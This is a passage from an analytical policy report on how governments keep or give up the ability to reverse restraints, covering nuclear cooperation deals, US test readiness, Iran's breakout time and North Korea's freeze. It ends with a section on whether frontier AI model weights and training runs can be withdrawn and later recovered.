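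Participants in the evaluation had also recommended that suppliers settle their criteria before signing long-term contracts. The Reagan administration did something similar for Japan in 1987, when it agreed to give advance consent to reprocessing. Japan could then plan with more confidence, and the United States gave up most of the leverage that came from deciding case by case.

The agreement that the United Arab Emirates signed with the United States in 2009 is stricter. The Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on their territory. The agreement also contains a relaxation condition, under which the Emirates' terms should be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If the United States gives such a country better terms, the Emirates can ask for talks on amending their agreement to match.

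That clause made the promise easier to give, because the Emirates did not have to fear that a rival would get a better deal by holding out. It also makes the promise depend on American policy towards other countries. The clause provides for talks and does not lift the ban automatically, but if the United States had let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, it would find it hard to refuse the Emirates.

### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

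South Korea has long asked why it cannot reprocess spent fuel as Japan does. During George W. Bush's presidency, American officials helped it study pyroprocessing, a method that leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements, and some of them argued that this method was not reprocessing. Critics replied that the mixture was only slightly harder to misuse than pure plutonium. The revised 2015 agreement between the two countries kept the American right of consent and set up a commission to discuss how South Korea might use pyroprocessing.

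In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, subject to that agreement and to American law. This was a large change of position, though it did not amount to consent. That month, the United States and Saudi Arabia also declared that they had finished negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement. In its summary, the White House promised strong nonproliferation standards but did not mention enrichment, which Saudi Arabia had refused to renounce. If the final terms allow enrichment, they could trigger the Emirates' clause.

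### Buying out the option

The Obama administration called the Emirates' agreement to forgo enrichment and reprocessing a "gold standard". Taiwan accepted similar terms, but Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia did not. In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) proposed offering allies incentives to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Volpe argued that denying them the technology was becoming less effective because they could buy reactors from Russia, France and eventually China, with fewer conditions. Punishing an ally would damage the alliance as well as the nuclear programme.

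Volpe therefore suggested offering a country a package of political, economic and military help before it builds anything. Once it has plants and trained staff, it has more to lose by giving them up, so persuading it would take a larger offer. He thought the approach might work in Saudi Arabia or Jordan but had probably come too late for Japan and South Korea.

Volpe acknowledges a serious risk of moral hazard, meaning that the payment may encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Suppose the United States pays 8 for a promise not to enrich. A government that never wanted to enrich could spend 2 on feasibility studies and speeches about its nuclear rights, and gain 6. The United States could identify the serious programmes by waiting to see who builds a plant, but by then the buyout would be too expensive. At the early stage Volpe recommends, a real programme and a bluff may both consist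 mostly of documents.

Paying in instalments would reduce a different risk, that a country takes the money and later changes its mind. Guaranteed fuel or security assistance that stops if enrichment begins gives the country something to lose each year. Instalments would not deter a country that is bluffing, because it can collect them as easily as a lump sum. The Emirates' clause may do more to discourage bluffing. If a concession to one country means offering similar terms to another, the United States has a stronger reason to refuse both, and countries that expect a refusal have less reason to hold out.

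## How did the United States stop nuclear tests and keep the ability to resume?

A directive that President Clinton signed in November 1993 requires the Department of Energy to be able to explode a nuclear weapon under the Nevada desert within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision to do so. The government has paid people to maintain that ability ever since. When President Carter deferred reprocessing, by contrast, he did not say how quickly an American company should be able to start again.

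### From nine months to a treaty

The United States reports having carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). A 1963 treaty moved the tests underground, and a 1974 treaty capped their size. In October 1991 the Soviet Union declared a moratorium. Majorities of both parties in Congress responded with a nine-month American moratorium, over the objections of George H. W. Bush's administration, according to Kimball's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* (2024). Bush signed it in October 1992 as part of a larger spending bill, nine days after the last American test.

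The law allowed a few more tests after the nine-month moratorium and banned all tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Clinton conducted none of the permitted tests. He extended the moratorium in July 1993, and talks on a worldwide ban began in January 1994.

Negotiators had to decide how small an explosion the treaty should forbid. According to *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a Heritage Foundation critique of Clinton's policy, the Senate voted 56 to 44 on 4 August 1995 to fund tests that a complete ban would rule out. A week later Clinton chose a complete ban anyway. This "zero-yield" standard forbids any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms causes a larger one. Clinton had a diplomatic reason to hurry, because the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed that spring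 to extend it indefinitely and, as Clinton (1997) recalled in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, had put a test ban at the top of their programme of action.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and President Clinton signed it at once. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the treaty in October 1999 with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting present. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and by December 2025 only 35 of the 44 had a ratification in place.

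India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which met the 1992 law's condition for ending its prohibition on testing. No president resumed testing, and the American moratorium has since depended on each president's choice to continue it.

### Clinton's six safeguards

Clinton attached six safeguards to his zero-yield decision. The White House (1995) presented them as conditions for the United States to enter a test ban, and *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (White House, 1997) listed them again when the treaty went to the Senate. Kennedy had made similar promises in 1963 to win support for ending atmospheric tests.

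Safeguard A is science-based stockpile stewardship, a programme for keeping warheads safe and reliable without exploding any. Its staff take warheads apart to look for signs of ageing and simulate explosions on supercomputers, checking the results against old test data and new experiments. Safeguard B commits the government to maintaining modern weapons laboratories, with research good enough to attract and keep able scientists. Safeguard C commits the government to keeping the basic ability to test again if the treaty stops binding the United States.

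The next two safeguards, D and E, concern other countries. Safeguard D funds research into detecting foreign tests. In his remarks that day, Clinton admitted that existing systems could not detect very small explosions with high confidence (White House, 1995). Under Safeguard E, the United States promises to improve its intelligence on foreign arsenals and weapons programmes generally.

Safeguard F sets out when the United States might leave the treaty. If the secretaries of defence and energy told the president that they could no longer vouch for a type of warhead critical to deterrence, he would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to withdraw and resume testing. The treaty permits withdrawal when a country's "supreme national interests" are at stake. Clinton said he did not expect any president to have to withdraw.

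Safeguard F is a much better relaxation condition than the one President Ford set for reprocessing, because it says who decides and what they have to judge. To inform that judgement, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command now assess the warheads every year. In August 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme within the Energy Department, said there were "no technical reasons" to test. But Safeguard F covers only faults in American warheads, and gives no guidance on what to do if another country tests or American officials suspect that one has.

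### Keeping the site ready

An underground test needs a deep shaft or tunnel, a seal strong enough to hold in radioactive gas, and instruments that can record an explosion in the instant before it destroys them. It also needs people who know how to make these work together. The Energy Department therefore kept the Nevada site open and staffed, ran exercises, and kept a roster of retired testers it could call back. Less than three months after Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the department published a plan that kept readiness to resume testing as one of the site's missions (Federal Register, 1996).

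Much of the practice comes from subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium in an amount and arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Neither the treaty nor the moratorium forbids these experiments. The United States had carried out 34 of them by May 2024, and NNSA wants to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Subcritical experiments do not exercise every skill needed for a nuclear test. *Test Readiness*, an explanation from the department's Nevada office, says that non-nuclear experiments do not need some of the very fast recording equipment that a nuclear test does. The laboratories have to run other experiments to stay practised with it.

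The Nevada site averaged about 22 nuclear tests a year over four decades, so crews could learn each job by repeating it. Nobody has had that practice since the last test in 1992. A technician who was 25 then is now about 59, and the roster of retired staff will not stay useful for many more years. New recruits can learn to measure how plutonium behaves under pressure, but they have never had to contain a nuclear explosion.

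### Were the targets met?

In 2002 the first official check, the Department of Energy Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program*, warned that the department's ability to test within two to three years was at risk. According to the Arms Control Association, NNSA replied that it could resume testing on an "appropriate" timescale, which did not commit it to three years. Other officials objected, more reasonably, that the auditors had looked only at the Nevada site, although the laboratories had the greatest technical skill.

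George W. Bush's administration wanted to be able to test within 18 months, though it insisted it had no plans to test. An official estimated that preparations would cost $15 million a year, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Transforming Test Site could have an annual price tag of $15 million*. Both houses of Congress approved that sum, and the House also asked for readiness within 12 months. Congress then told the Energy Department to plan for readiness times of 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. The department settled on 18 because it gave the administration a "reasonable level of flexibility", according to Kucia's *Energy Department Endorses Shorter Preparation for Nuclear Test*.

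The proposed 18-month target did not last. The Department of Energy told Congress in *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) that the requirement was still 24 to 36 months, under Clinton's directive. The U.S. Code's *Study on nuclear test readiness postures* requires the department to report every two years on the skills and equipment it would need for a test, but NNSA has had no separate budget for readiness since 2010. In 2022 the Biden administration set a target of 36 months, twice what officials had proposed twenty years earlier. That target was for a test of an existing weapon with "limited diagnostics", which would measure less, and the administration assumed that the government could overcome the legal and regulatory barriers.

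A 2012 National Academies study concluded that environmental, health and safety rules would determine the timetable more than the technical work would. A president could shorten the 36 months by declaring a national emergency and waiving those rules. The timetable also depends on the test's purpose, because a test meant only to show that a government can explode a bomb needs far fewer instruments than one meant to investigate a fault.

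The present cost of readiness is hard to establish because the money is spread across larger programmes. NNSA requested $4.2 billion for its main research and engineering programme for 2026. The 2002 figure of $15 million would be less than half of one per cent of that. Readiness looks cheap because stewardship already pays for the laboratories and most of the people. But Congress can no longer tell from one budget line whether readiness is declining, and no one can fully check the official estimate of 36 months without conducting a nuclear test.

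### A way back as the price of entry

Ritchie, in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, calls this kind of arrangement "reversible irreversibility". He argues that keeping a way out may be the only reason a government accepts a restraint that is meant to last. The government can keep the capability itself, as the United States did with test readiness, or replace it with another that does the same job. The United States did the latter with stewardship, which provides the confidence in warheads that tests once provided.

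The worked example suggests that test readiness makes the American promise less credible and stewardship makes it more credible, although both count as safeguards. Readiness makes it easier to resume testing. Stewardship, if it is a good substitute for testing, lowers T, the gain from resuming, because a government that can vouch for its warheads without exploding them has less reason to test.

A substitute for testing can still make a halt less persuasive to other countries. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in November 2025 that the halt leaves Russia and China at a disadvantage, because the United States carried out many more tests and has much better computers. India refused to sign the test-ban treaty in 1996, objecting that it let advanced countries go on improving their weapons in laboratories. As with reprocessing, the United States was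 asking others to give up something it needed less than they did.

The dates rule out the simplest version of Ritchie's argument, that the United States stopped testing because it had secured the ability to resume. Testing stopped because Congress overrode the administration's objections, before Clinton signed his directive or announced the safeguards. The safeguards were then not enough to get the test-ban treaty through the Senate, where it fell 19 votes short of the 67 needed in a full Senate. The Senate had approved the earlier treaty that Kennedy's safeguards accompanied by 80 votes to 19, but that treaty allowed underground tests to continue, so senators were agreeing to much less.

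A weaker version is more plausible. The 1992 law limited the moratorium to nine months, permitted a few tests after that, and made an exception if another country tested. These provisions may have won votes that a permanent ban would have lost. The 1995 safeguards probably made it easier for the laboratories and the military to accept zero yield. Senators in 1999 had less reason to be reassured, since stewardship was only a few years old and many of its most important machines were unfinished. Stewardship has a much longer record now, but no president has asked the Senate to vote again.

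We also can't tell how much the safeguards have helped the moratorium last. Presidents who had no technical need for a test, and who expected Russia and China to test if the United States did, might have held back even if the Nevada site had closed.

### France dismantles its test site

France gave up the means to resume testing that the United States had kept. President Jacques Chirac resumed tests in the South Pacific in 1995, after a pause of about three years, and Australia and New Zealand protested strongly. He then said that France would renounce all tests, even of the smallest weapons, once the series ended. *Inching Toward Global Ban on Nuclear Testing*, in the Los Angeles Times, attributed that promise to the protests. France carried out its last test in January 1996, ratified the treaty in April 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test site. It also shut and began dismantling its military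 plants at Marcoule, which had made plutonium, and Pierrelatte, which had made highly enriched uranium.

If demolishing a test site makes a promise not to test more believable, other governments should have trusted France more than the United States. There is little sign that the demolition changed what any of them did. India and Pakistan tested the month after France ratified the treaty, and the U.S. Senate rejected it the following year. The Congressional Research Service treats the United States, Britain and France alike as observing zero yield, although the United States has a test site on standby and France has none. American officials direct their suspicions at Russia and China. Both have working test sites, but both are also American rivals, so it is unclear from the accusations whether the sites or the rivalry matters more.

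France's demolition of its test site was also less final than it looks, because France kept its warheads, a stock of fissile material and civil plants for reprocessing and enrichment. It also built its own simulation programme to replace the tests, so it adopted Ritchie's second form, substitution, without the first. The site's Pacific neighbours had the clearest reason to value the demolition, since their main complaint was about explosions in their region. A French president who wanted to test again would have to find a new site and persuade the people living near it, which is a larger obstacle than any an American president faces in Nevada.

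### The call to resume

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this was puzzling, because the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question, and in December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether any policy had changed.

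The State Department's senior arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators in March 2026 that the government was still assessing how to carry out the order. He said nobody had discussed tests in the atmosphere, but he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), a Reuters report. He argued that Russia and China were testing in secret, which put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the claim, and some experts doubt it. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, later said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparations to resume explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

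"Equal basis" resembles the foreign-test clause in the 1992 law, but it is harder to apply. Nobody doubted that India and Pakistan had tested in 1998, but the present dispute is about explosions too small to detect easily, and Russia and China may think the treaty allows some of them. If the United States answered a suspected small explosion with a full-sized test, it would go well beyond an equal basis.

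Supporters of testing have made other arguments. One former Trump official wanted to test new weapons to preserve American superiority, and another wanted immediate readiness so that the president could respond quickly to rivals. In 2020 some advocates thought a test might help bring Russia and China into arms talks. Hecker replies that a general return to testing would help the countries that have most to learn. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports the same view from other specialists, who expected foreign governments to follow an American test and catch up. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would "respond in kind" if others tested. Hecker's argument seems stronger, because the United States has already conducted more than a thousand tests and can expect to learn less from another one than China can.

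The most visible activity in Nevada since then came on 30 September 2026, when NNSA set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The explosives were in a large cavity about 300 metres down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Setting off an explosion in such a cavity, a technique called decoupling, muffles the shock waves that sensors pick up. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reports that the Energy Department believes China used decoupling in a 2020 test. The experiment is the kind of research promised under Safeguard D, though it presumably also gave crews some practice at preparing a large underground explosion.

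*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that a federal safety board complained to Congress in the summer after officials denied it unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous work at the site. The dispute may be unrelated to testing, but safety rules account for much of the official timetable for resuming tests, so weaker oversight could shorten it.

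By December 2026 the United States had announced neither a nuclear explosion nor a decision to carry one out. If Trump decided that month to conduct a test, the standard timetable would put it between December 2028 and December 2029. His term ends in January 2029, so unless he waived the rules or settled for a simpler explosion, his successor would probably have to decide whether to carry it out.

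## How is the time needed to undo a restraint measured and negotiated?

The 24 to 36 months for an American nuclear test is a government's estimate of its own abilities. The United States and its partners had a harder task in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They had to estimate how quickly Iran could produce the material for a bomb, and then persuade Iran to accept terms that would lengthen that time from two or three months to about a year.

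### When the clock starts and stops

In these talks, breakout time meant only the time from a decision by Iran to use its enrichment plants for weapons material until it had enough for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that Iran would reach that stage well before it had the bomb itself.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), breakout time, the time a country needs to produce enough material for a bomb, depends on its enrichment capacity, how much uranium it holds and how far that uranium is already enriched. Suppose, in invented units, that a bomb's worth of material takes 120 units of work, that the uranium in store has already had 60 of them, and that the plants can do 5 a month. Breakout then takes 60 / 5, or 12 months. If Iran insisted on keeping twice as many machines, it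 could reach the same 12 months by giving up its whole stock, since 120 / 10 is also 12. Negotiators could therefore trade machines against material and compare packages by their breakout time. The agreement does not explicitly require a one-year breakout time, according to an earlier edition of the same report.

The real inputs are much less certain. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport and Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) lists what analysts have to guess, such as how well Iran's newer centrifuges work, how many would break, and how quickly Iran could add more. Analysts often make worst-case assumptions. In June 2020, their estimates of Iran's breakout time ranged from three to six months. These estimates also cover only enough material for one bomb, although few governments would risk relying on a single untested weapon, and material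 for several would take longer.

### Why a year?

When the talks ended, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for the rest of the work on a weapon, and that it could do this work while enriching uranium. The total time therefore depended on the slower task. The agreement lengthened the enrichment time from two or three months to a year, but because the other work would take a year anyway, on these estimates it did not lengthen the time to a first weapon.

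The agreement slowed the step that other governments were more likely to notice, since enriching uranium at a plant that inspectors visit is harder to hide than designing a weapon. Iran could have finished the hidden work first and enriched last, the order Albert Wohlstetter had feared with plutonium. Before the agreement, other governments would then have had two or three months to react. Under it, they would have had about a year. Breakout time is therefore a rough estimate of the response window in this worst case, provided that inspectors notice the enrichment at once.

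Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official under President Obama, wrote that the one-year goal was meant to allow time "to generate an international response". Whether a year is enough depends on how fast governments act, which is hard to test in advance. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time also helped with "explaining the deal and selling it politically". Critics used the same number against the deal, complaining that it achieved only a year, and only for the first decade. The limits behind the estimate were due to start expiring in January 2026.

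### The terms, from easiest to hardest to undo

Some of Iran's promises limited what it did with the plants it kept. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium in gas form, or the equivalent in other forms. Iran could break the first limit by deciding to enrich further and the second by letting its stockpile grow.

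For ten years Iran would also enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them its oldest model. It put thousands of others into storage under IAEA seal. To undo this, its technicians would have to cut the seals and reinstall the machines, much as North Korea could have put back the parts it had stored.

In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Iran could not count on getting the uranium back, but it could make more. The hardest step to undo was at Arak, where Iran had an unfinished reactor that might have produced plutonium for weapons. Workers removed the core and filled it with concrete, so Iran would have needed to build a new one. Iran may have prepared to reverse even this step, since its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, claimed in 2019 that it had quietly bought spare tubes for the core.

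### How Iran undid them

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. Iran kept to the agreement's limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at about twelve months. In May 2019 Iran said it would start exceeding the limits, and by July it had broken the caps on both its uranium stockpile and its enrichment level.

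By June 2020 Iran held more than five times the permitted amount of low-enriched uranium and was enriching with over 6,100 of its old centrifuges and several hundred newer ones. In 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By March 2022 a State Department official put its breakout time at as little as one week.

Iran never rebuilt the Arak core, and Israel bombed the site in June 2025. The most physical of the deal's terms therefore lasted longest, but this made little difference because a country that can enrich uranium freely does not need plutonium for a bomb. The export of enriched uranium was similarly a weaker obstacle than it looked, because Iran kept the centrifuges that could replace the stock.

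Iran told the IAEA about its breaches in advance and said it would reverse them if the other parties delivered the promised sanctions relief. Davenport and Masterson took this as evidence that Iran was applying pressure rather than racing for a bomb. Iran could export its uranium again and put machines back under seal, but it could not undo what its engineers had learned. State Department officials said that even a full return to the 2015 limits would leave breakout time at less than a year, because Iran now knew how to run better centrifuges.

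In May 2025 American military intelligence still estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week, but American agencies judged that year that Iran was not building a weapon. So for three years Iran was about a week from having enough material for a bomb and apparently chose not to make it. This is good evidence for Davenport and Masterson's view that breakout time measures what a government can do but gives little indication of what it intends.

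### Freeze and disablement in North Korea

North Korea's 1994 freeze lasted longer than the Iran agreement and ended more abruptly. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and in November the United States and its partners stopped delivering the fuel oil they had promised. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its reactor, which was running about two months later. The freeze had left some 8,000 used fuel rods in storage at Yongbyon. These already contained plutonium, so they were a quicker source of bomb material than the reactor. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed them.

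The disablement that followed was meant to make a second restart slower. North Korea shut down and sealed the Yongbyon plants in July 2007, and its workers began disabling them a few months later under American supervision (Hecker, 2008). *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation* (Kim, 2008) reports that Siegfried Hecker thought North Korea would need 6 to 18 months to regain its old production rate of about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The range was wide because the time needed depended on how far the disablement went. North Korea controlled the pace of the work. According to the Arms Control Association, the American negotiator Christopher Hill told senators that early in 2008 North Korea had cut the work from three shifts a day to one.

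In June 2008 North Korea handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities, and in return President George W. Bush announced that he would take the country off American terrorism and sanctions blacklists (PBS, 2008). The next day North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of invited reporters. Losing the tower was only a minor obstacle to restarting the reactor, because its operators later cooled it with river water instead.

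The exchange broke down within two months. The United States would not remove North Korea from the terrorism list until it accepted a plan for checking its declaration, while North Korea said it had already done what the United States had asked. According to Crail's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (2008), North Korea stopped the disablement and began work to restart the reprocessing plant. In *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008), Arms Control Wonk took this seriously as a signal but thought little had physically changed. The United States removed North Korea from the list that October and the disablement resumed, but the argument over inspection continued, and North Korea left the talks in April 2009.

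North Korea then reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded, and said it had finished by the end of August. The reactor stayed idle until 2013. North Korea vowed on 2 April that year to restart it, and satellite images showed signs of operation in late August. After another long shutdown, the reactor restarted in July 2021.

| Restraint or reward | Reversal announced | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
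| North Korea's freeze | December 2002 | Reactor running, February 2003 | About 2 |
| North Korea's disabled reprocessing plant | April 2009 | Stored fuel reprocessed by the end of August, by its own account | About 4 |
| North Korea's disabled reactor | April 2013 | Signs of operation, late August 2013 | About 5 |
| Iran's caps on stock and enrichment level | May 2019 | Both exceeded, July 2019 | 2 |
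| Iran's one-year breakout time | May 2019 | Three to six months, June 2020 | 13 |
| Iran's one-year breakout time | May 2019 | As little as one week, March 2022 | 34 |
| American sanctions relief for Iran | May 2018 | Main sanctions back in force, November 2018 | 6 |

These figures show how long each government took, which may differ from how long it needed. Iran deliberately went slowly to keep up the pressure. North Korea may have begun repairing the reactor before it announced the restart, in which case five months is too short. Disablement still seems to have added only a few months to the restart time, and North Korea chose to leave the reactor off for four years.

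### Withdrawing the reward

The United States could stop honoring its side of the Iran nuclear deal more easily than Iran could resume large-scale enrichment. The Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) identified several ways for an administration to do so. Trump did not need a vote in Congress or a finding that Iran had cheated. Much of the sanctions relief came from waivers that presidents had to keep renewing, so the main sanctions could return within six months.

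In the worked example, an owner who loses little by reversing a restraint holds back only if the expected penalty is large. The same was true of the United States, which lost almost nothing directly by reversing. The main penalty it faced was that Iran might resume enrichment. Iran imposed that penalty gradually, which left room for a compromise but did not bring the United States back to the agreement.

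Some rewards are harder to withdraw. North Korea had burned the fuel oil it received before 2002, and Iran had regained access to frozen funds. A giver who fears cheating will prefer to provide the reward in instalments, as with Volpe's proposed buyouts, but the other side must then worry that the instalments will stop. Iran took most of its physical steps at the start, in exchange for sanctions relief that depended on the next US president. Trading steps that take equally long to undo would have been a better match, though it is hard to find a sanction that is as difficult to restore as a reactor core filled with concrete.

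The agreement did include a way to withdraw rewards. If any of the other participants complained of a serious breach, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The snapback solved part of the enforcement problem that Perkovich and Acton describe. But by then Iran had been exceeding the limits for six years, and Israel and the United States had already bombed its plants, so the threat of sanctions could prevent little.

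### Secret plants

Critics of breakout time object that it covers only the plants outsiders know about. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use declared plants, although the American government had long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. A government can lengthen its official breakout time while building a hidden route to a bomb.

Defenders of the agreement reply that inspectors were there to prevent a breakout at a secret plant. They monitored Iran's centrifuge programme as well as its enrichment plants, so Iran would have had to equip a secret plant with centrifuges from outside the monitored workshops. Before and after the agreement took effect, IAEA and American officials said they were confident of detecting a breakout at either a declared or a secret site. Outsiders had exposed Iran's plants at Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009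 before either was working. Neither the IAEA nor the American government has publicly described evidence of secret production since.

This record is encouraging, but it includes only the plants that somebody found. In November 2010, North Korea showed Hecker a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon that it had built after expelling inspectors, and he suspected that it had first gained experience at another site. The freeze and the disablement had both focused on plutonium, so even a perfect estimate of the reactor's restart time would have missed the enrichment route.

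The reply also depends on inspectors keeping their access, and a government can end that access long before it breaks out. Iran stopped the agreement's extra monitoring in February 2021, when its breakout time was still months. Inspections also have to become more frequent as breakout time shrinks. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That is ample if breakout takes a year, but a country that needs a week could in principle finish between checks.

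### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), but left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

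Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a weapon in three to six months, and afterwards in nine months to a year, according to Bulin, in *Reuters*. The estimated time had therefore doubled or tripled. The agencies kept the longer estimate after a second American and Israeli campaign, which began in February 2026 and aimed mostly at conventional forces. Israel National News' *US report* calls the same nine months to a year "breakout time". Comparing it with the earlier breakout estimate of less than a week, which did not measure the time to build a weapon, would wrongly suggest that the strikes had slowed Iran about fortyfold.

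Even that gain may not have given other governments longer to respond, because the strikes also ended inspection at the damaged sites. Governments have almost three months to act if inspectors notice a three-month effort in its first week, but only one month if nobody notices a nine-month effort until the eighth month.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections in September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). But Iran formally ended the arrangement that month when the agency's board passed a resolution on the country, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending their war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The head of the IAEA expected inspections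 to follow, while Iran said they would have to wait for a final deal.

The United States and North Korea had also disagreed about the order of steps in 2008. In such disputes, each side wants the other to concede first, because whoever goes first has less to bargain with if the other stops.

By November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost a year and a half. It also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared just before the 2025 strikes and inspectors had never visited. The available signs were mildly reassuring, though they could not rule out work at an unmonitored site. The American director of national intelligence testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and in October the IAEA's head saw no sign of attempts to repair the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي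 يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

The same events offer a rough test of whether a year is enough for an international response. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, but the board did not report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026 (Murphy, 2026). It had repeatedly delayed that step to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government (2026). The formal procedure therefore took fifteen months, longer than the breakout time that negotiators had worked to secure.

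On 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed plants unless it condemned the attacks on them. Iran also wanted a final agreement and practical steps towards lifting American sanctions before discussing inspections there, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

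## Which parts of a frontier AI capability can be withdrawn and later recovered?

AI weights can be copied, whereas Iran can move the uranium that inspectors have lost track of but cannot duplicate it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive, which is easier to hide than the plutonium in Schelling's freezer.

An AI capability depends on model weights, data, methods, staff and chips, and a developer can lose or regain each of these separately.

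### Published, stored and deleted weights

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can take down the download page or change the licence, but it cannot recall the copies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for hacking skill, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the options to monitor users, ban them, or withdraw the model are "lost permanently" once the weights are published.

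Many users want this permanence. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines knows that no provider can change or discontinue it. Publishing a model is a commitment in Schelling's sense, like burning a bridge, but it commits the developer to spreading a capability instead of restraining it.

The harm may become clear only after release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. If Z.ai regretted publishing the model, it could release a safer successor, but attackers could keep using the old one.

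A company that stops offering a model can keep the weights in storage and put the model back into service once it has chips free to run it, probably within hours or days. The owner in the worked example paid 10 to stay ready for a year, but storing weights costs almost nothing. Because the company can keep this option so cheaply, withdrawing the model gives rivals little evidence that it won't bring the model back. The main risk is theft, since a thief could publish the weights.

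Deleting every copy of a frontier model would be closer to dismantlement. The developer would have to train the model again, which would probably take months and most of the original expense. The new model would differ slightly, because training involves random choices, but it would probably have similar abilities if the developer still had the data, code and staff. Deletion is also very hard to prove. Inspectors could visit the test site that France dismantled, but they couldn't rule out copies elsewhere by inspecting an empty server.

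### Training runs, data, methods and staff

During training, a developer's software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the unfinished weights and the other information needed to continue. Stopping a run loses only the work since the last checkpoint, and engineers can in principle restart it the same day. If the developer wants to fix something first, it can still recover the run but loses the weeks spent on the fix. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August 2026 only after introducing new safety and security requirements.

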